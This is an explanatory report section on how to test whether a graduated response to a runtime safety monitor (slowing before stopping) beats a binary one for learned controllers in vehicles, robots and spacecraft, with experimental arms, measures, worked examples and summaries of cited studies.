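The evidence from cars, trains and spacecraft does not show whether a graduated rule is safer than a binary one, because the systems compared always differed in other ways too. In the driver-model studies, for example, the two models also detected cut-ins differently. An experiment that isolates the effect of graduation has to vary only the response to the monitor.

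### Four arms

Every arm of the experiment should use the same trained AI, monitor, final fallback, scenarios and faults. For the obstacle detector, whose monitor gives a trust score between 0 and 1, the arms could look like this:

| Arm | Score of 0.60 or more | Score from 0.40 to 0.60 | Score below 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Normal speed | Normal speed | Normal speed |
| Late binary rule | Normal speed | Normal speed | Stop |
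| Early binary rule | Normal speed | Stop | Stop |
| Graduated rule | Normal speed | Lower speed | Stop |

The graduated rule differs from each binary rule only in the middle column. Comparing it with the late binary rule measures the effect of slowing down instead of carrying on, and comparing it with the early one measures the effect of slowing down instead of stopping. Comparing the two binary rules with each other measures the effect of reacting sooner.

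Without the early binary rule, the comparison would attribute the benefit of reacting sooner to the graduated levels. Suppose a car is approaching an obstacle in fog at 20 m/s. The score drops below 0.60 when the obstacle is 80 metres away, and below 0.40 two and a half seconds later. With the late binary rule, the car starts to brake 30 metres from the obstacle and hits it at about 6 m/s. With the graduated rule, the car has already slowed to 14 m/s when the score drops below 0.40, and it stops 21 metres short of the obstacle.

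With the early binary rule, the car stops 47 metres short of the obstacle, so reacting sooner was enough to prevent the collision. A test without this rule would make it seem that the levels prevented it. The middle level helps when the alarm is false. If there had been no obstacle, the graduated rule would have delayed the car by a few seconds, while the early binary rule would have brought it to a complete stop.

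Both rules also need the same condition for returning to normal speed. If the binary rule holds the vehicle for a minute after every alarm and the graduated rule lets it speed up as soon as the score recovers, part of the difference in their results comes from that condition. Similarly, both rules should use hysteresis or neither should.

### What an earlier threshold can explain

Cao and colleagues compared their blending method, AutoSafe, with a Simplex switch at five thresholds each. At the lowest, the switch intervenes only at the edge of the safe set, and at the highest, the backup is always in control. The table shows each method's best average score among the thresholds at which it had no safety violations:

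| Simulated task | AutoSafe | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 478 | 431 |
| Regulating blood glucose | −131 | −124 |
| Flying a drone to a target | 741 | 23 |
| Walking a four-legged robot over rough ground | 2,015 | 1,970 |

In the main comparison, the switch averaged 50 violations on the drone task. With an earlier threshold it had none, which removes AutoSafe's safety advantage on that task. AutoSafe still scored much higher, because the switch hardly ever got the drone to its target. On the walking task, the remaining 45-point difference is small compared with the variation between runs, which was several hundred points.

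Picking the best threshold after seeing the results makes both methods look better than they are. Each AI also learned under its own rule, so the scores mix the rule's effect on control with its effect on training. A team could separate these effects by training one network under each rule and testing each network under both rules.

### What to measure

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Harm and its severity | Every collision, with the impact speed and what the vehicle hit |
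| Missed hazards | Hazards that got no response, or one that came too late |
| False interventions | Responses with no hazard present, counted separately for each level |
| Service time lost | The delay compared with the same run without a rule |
| Time in each level | The total and the longest single stay |
| Abruptness of commands | The strongest braking and how quickly it builds up |
| Number of transitions | Changes of level per hour, including quick reversals |
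| Computing time | The longest time per decision as well as the average |
| Verification effort | The thresholds, transitions and test cases that engineers must justify, and the hours this takes |

False interventions need to be counted separately at each level because a false slowdown and a false emergency stop carry very different risks. The test also has to include enough ordinary driving to measure how often each occurs. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) describes a pedestrian-detector monitor that raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary simulated scenarios, but calculates that the actual rate could still be as high as 3.6% per scenario. If each scenario represented a minute of driving, that would be about two false alarms an hour.

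*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) says a good monitor should make a system safer without making it less available. Measurements of lost service time should include all the time until the vehicle resumes its task. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a robot that has reached a safe state may not have finished its job and may need help to continue.

The simpler rule can take less computing time. In measurements by Cao and colleagues, the switch averaged 0.3 to 2.9 milliseconds per decision, depending on the task, while AutoSafe took 2.8 to 4.3 milliseconds and a barrier filter took 8 to 9. The switch is fast partly because the neural network does not have to run while the backup is in control.

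### How transitions multiply

With n levels and no restrictions, a system can make n × (n − 1) different transitions, because it can move from each level to any of the others. Most ladders allow fewer transitions. If the system can move only to a neighbouring level or directly to a stop, it can make 3n − 4.

| Levels | Unrestricted transitions | Neighbouring levels and direct stops | Possible sequences of three unrestricted transitions |
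|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 24 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 108 |
| 5 | 20 | 11 | 320 |

The last column matters if the rule has dwell times or hysteresis, because its response depends on what happened just before. Engineers can reduce the work by letting the system move only towards less authority until someone resets it. A four-level ladder then has six possible transitions, and only one sequence that uses three of them.

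### A worked example: 1,000 episodes with 10 hazards

In an invented example, a binary rule and a graduated rule each run through the same 1,000 episodes, 10 of which contain a hazard:

| | Binary rule | Graduated rule |
|---|---|---|
| Missed hazards | 1 | 0 |
| False stops of 60 seconds | 20 | 15 |
| False slowdowns of 5 seconds | 0 | 120 |
| Service time lost to false interventions | 1,200 s | 1,500 s |

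The graduated rule missed fewer hazards but lost 300 seconds more, so neither rule is better on both measures. The binary rule might also have caught the tenth hazard if it had been allowed to lose as much time. The team should make the binary rule more sensitive until it also loses 1,500 seconds (25 false stops), then count its misses again.

If the binary rule now misses nothing, the two rules are equal on misses and lost time. The choice then depends on other factors, such as whether 25 hard stops are worse than 15 hard stops and 120 slowdowns. If the binary rule still misses one hazard, the graduated rule has done better with the same lost time, but one miss in ten hazards could easily be due to chance.

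The McNemar test from the earlier example can give a p-value below 0.05 with as few as six hazards that only one rule misses, provided the same rule misses all six. If the binary rule misses 10% of hazards and the graduated rule almost none, a test with 80 hazards has about an 80% chance of producing at least six such cases. At one hazard per 100 episodes, a test with 80 hazards requires about 8,000 episodes.

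A team can use fewer resources by running two separate tests, one with 80 or more staged hazards to count misses and one with ordinary driving to count false interventions. It can then combine the results using the frequency of hazards in real service. Detecting small differences takes even more data. Zhong and colleagues ran 600 simulated episodes with each version of their robot controller, and a difference of three percentage points in completed tasks was still not statistically significant.

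### The price of a missed hazard

The original result, with 20 false stops, can also favour either rule, depending on how heavily a missed hazard is weighted against lost service. If one missed hazard counts as much as M seconds of lost service, the graduated rule is better when M is more than 300. Nobody would set M at 300 or less for a pedestrian, but it might be below 300 for a cardboard box on the track.

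A false stop can also cost more than the 60 seconds it lasts, for example because a following driver may run into the car. Let S be this extra cost for each false stop and W the extra cost for each false slowdown, both in seconds. The graduated rule is then better if:

M + 5S > 300 + 120W

If each false stop counts as more than 60 extra seconds of delay and slowdowns carry no extra penalty, the graduated rule is better even if missed hazards carry no penalty. But if each slowdown annoys passengers as much as 5 extra seconds of delay, the right-hand side rises from 300 to 900. The team should set these penalties before the test, or report the range of penalties for which each rule is better.

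### A test on a somersaulting robot

Few studies with a learned component come close to this design. *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a racing car with a five-tier speed rule, which slows the car as its neural network becomes less certain about the track ahead and finally stops it. Measurements of wheel speed confirm that the car follows the rule, but they don't show whether a binary rule would have worked as well.

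The closest match is *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (Ju, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which a neural network makes a simulated humanoid robot do a front flip while random disturbances push it off course. A second network acts as the monitor. Fifty times a second, it estimates the probability that the robot will get through the next second without falling, and it raises an alarm if that probability is 20% or less.

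The robot has two backups, which are also neural networks. One abandons the flip and tries to land on its feet, and the other accepts a fall but protects the head and hands. Ju and colleagues tested each backup with a binary rule and then combined both in a ladder. The ladder uses the landing backup if another network estimates that its chance of success is above 87%, and otherwise uses the protective fall. One version of the ladder chooses only once, while the other keeps checking and can switch from the landing to the protective fall but not back.

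| Rule | Flips completed | Falls | Head hits the ground | Hand hits the ground | Average peak force on the head in a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 62.1% | 37.9% | 27.7% | 36.6% | 955 N |
| Binary, landing | 59.6% | 7.4% | 5.0% | 7.4% | 1,076 N |
| Binary, protective fall | 59.6% | 40.4% | 2.0% | 11.8% | 22 N |
| Ladder, one choice | 59.6% | 26.2% | 2.2% | 9.3% | 62 N |
| Ladder, repeated checks | 59.6% | 26.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% | 29 N |

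The same alarm triggers all four rules, so the differences between them cannot come from one rule reacting sooner than another. The robot also completes the same share of flips under each rule, 2.5 percentage points lower than with no rule, because the alarm interrupts some flips that would have succeeded.

The ladder with repeated checks is clearly better than the binary rule with the protective fall. It has far fewer falls and slightly fewer head and hand impacts, although the average force on the head in a fall is a little higher. Whether the ladder is also better than the binary rule with the landing depends on how much harm a head impact adds to a fall. In every 100 flips, the ladder prevents 3.4 head impacts but causes 18.7 more falls, so it is better only if a head impact adds more than 5.5 times the harm of an ordinary fall. If hand impacts are as harmful as head impacts, this threshold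 rises to about nine times.

The 18.7 extra falls suggest that the ladder abandons the landing too readily. A requirement lower than 87% might preserve most of the head protection with fewer falls. The binary rule with the landing might also improve with an earlier alarm, because the robot would have more time to move its feet under its body. Ju and colleagues varied the alarm threshold for the ladder but report the two binary rules at only one setting. The study therefore has no results for an earlier binary alarm and does not compare the ladder with the strongest binary rule.

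The ladder takes little computing time. When the robot switches behaviour, the networks need 0.29 milliseconds on one processor core, or about 1.5% of the time available for each decision. In 15 of 18 trials on a real robot doing side flips, the behaviour the ladder selected achieved its aim. Those trials did not include the binary rules.

### One alarm, two responses

*RESCUE*, by Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), tests how much the response to an alarm matters when the alarm stays the same. The researchers used simulated robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They regularly saved the complete state of the simulator and the AI, then returned to each saved point and tried different continuations, 128,340 in all. Because the responses being compared start from the same moment, the researchers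 didn't have to decide which faults count as the same.

One response to an alarm was to stop and restart the task. The other, milder response was a scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses, lets go of the object if necessary and backs away before the AI tries again. Switching from the restart to the recovery reduced the extra penalty of acting on alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, depending on the monitor. This shows how much a comparison can depend on the quality of the fallback, although it doesn't test graduated rules, since both rules are binary.

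The milder response, recovery, did not always help. In the main test of one model, 66 attempts failed. In 14 of these, there was a point from which the AI still had a good chance of success if it simply continued. With recovery, 33 had such a point. But when the researchers weakened the AI with moderate noise, recovery reduced the number of attempts with such a point from 50 to 43 out of 51.

On the two main sets of tasks, no monitor was shown to be better than never intervening, with either response. The researchers derive a break-even false alarm rate that explains why restarting pays so rarely:

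break-even rate = odds of failure × share of failures caught × saving per caught failure / cost per false alarm

For one monitor, the odds of failure were 0.159 and it caught 88% of failures. Because its alarms came late, each failure it caught saved only 0.09 units, where one unit is the penalty for a restart. Each false alarm added a penalty of 1.24 units, for the restart and the new attempt. The monitor would therefore break even at a false alarm rate of about 1%, but its actual rate was 7.25%. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would break even at only about 3%.

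Here, too, the result depends on how much harm a missed hazard does. Every failure in these tests was an attempt that ran out of time, so failures caused only delay. If every failure also broke something worth one unit, and the alarm came early enough to prevent the damage, the break-even rate would rise to about 11% and the same monitor would be worth using.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also tested a rule that used no sensors and stopped every unfinished attempt after 168 steps. Its cost per completed task was 0.004 units higher than that of never intervening, while the monitor's was 0.084 units higher. A timer like this is easy to add to any comparison as a fifth arm, and it is worth adding because a monitor that does worse than a timer is not contributing useful information.

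### How operators respond to repeated warnings

Many graduated rules start with a warning, which prevents harm only if someone acts on it. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers of safety systems usually set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing a critical event, so most alarms are false. Operators then trust the alarms less and respond more slowly or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

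A single false warning can make drivers slower to respond to a later true one. In *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026) gave 80 drivers in a simulator three warnings, one of them false, that an emergency vehicle was approaching from behind. The emergency vehicle lost an average of 1.6 seconds waiting for drivers to move over if their first warning was true. If they had already had a false warning, it lost an average of 8.5 seconds at their first true one.

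By the third warning, which was true for everyone, the difference between the groups was no longer significant. Every driver had already received one true and one false warning, so the damage from an early false warning may be temporary if true ones follow. Spoken warnings also worked better than visual ones, with an average delay of 3.4 seconds compared with 5.4 seconds for visual warnings.

Earlier warnings can help if they are correct. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026), 46 young drivers watched dashcam videos and indicated on which side a hazard appeared. When a beep sounded half a second before the hazard began, they responded 0.08 seconds after the hazard began, compared with 0.29 seconds when the beep and the hazard started together. A car at 20 m/s travels about four metres in those 0.21 seconds. Accuracy was about three percentage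 points lower with the earliest beep than with no beep. Every video in this experiment contained a hazard, so the drivers had no reason to distrust the beep.

The evidence on less reliable warnings is mixed. Song and Wolfe cite simulator studies in which drivers braked sooner with warnings than without them, even though more than 20% of the warnings were false. According to research reviewed by Weibull and colleagues, a few false collision warnings do not change how people drive, but people do drive differently when most of the warnings are false.

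In the worked example, most responses are false under both rules. The binary rule stops for 9 hazards and makes 20 false stops, so 69% of its responses are false. If the graduated rule responds once to each of the 10 hazards, 93% of its responses are false. If it also announces each slowdown to an operator, the operator may soon start to ignore the announcements. The benefit measured with test subjects new to the system could then disappear in service.

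A test with operators should give each person only one rule, so that experience with one doesn't affect responses to the other. Sessions have to be long enough for false warnings to accumulate, and they should include real hazards both early and late. The team should also run the graduated rule with nobody responding to the warnings. If the system is still safe, as a train with the ETCS emergency brake is designed to be, the warnings aren't needed for safety and only have to make the service smoother.

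### Adapting the test to cars, trains and spacecraft

A train can use standstill as the final fallback in every arm of the comparison. Stopping is usually safe, so the early binary rule is a strong alternative, and the main argument for a middle level is that it loses less time. The team should measure lost time across the whole line, since a train that stops for a minute can also delay the trains behind it. The spare time in the timetable may absorb a slowdown of a few seconds.

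Every rule tested should end with the same fallback manoeuvre, such as reaching the hard shoulder. Stopping in a motorway lane can be more dangerous than the original fault, so if the binary rule had to stop there while the graduated rule could pull over, the test would mostly measure the difference between the fallbacks. The test should also include both light and heavy traffic, with simulated drivers that react to the car.

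A spacecraft has no equivalent of stopping, so the final fallback in each arm could be a retreat to a parking orbit, with a slower approach as the middle level. Fuel matters more than lost seconds. Suppose the spacecraft has enough spare fuel to change its speed by a total of 4 m/s, and each retreat and return uses 0.4 m/s of that. Ten false retreats would use up the spare fuel, and an eleventh would end the mission. A false intervention therefore does more harm when less fuel is left, whereas every false stop in the worked example did the same harm.

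The choice of threshold for the late binary rule is also more limited in orbit, because even the latest threshold has to leave the spacecraft enough time to stop. In the docking comparison, stopping from 10 m/s takes about two minutes.
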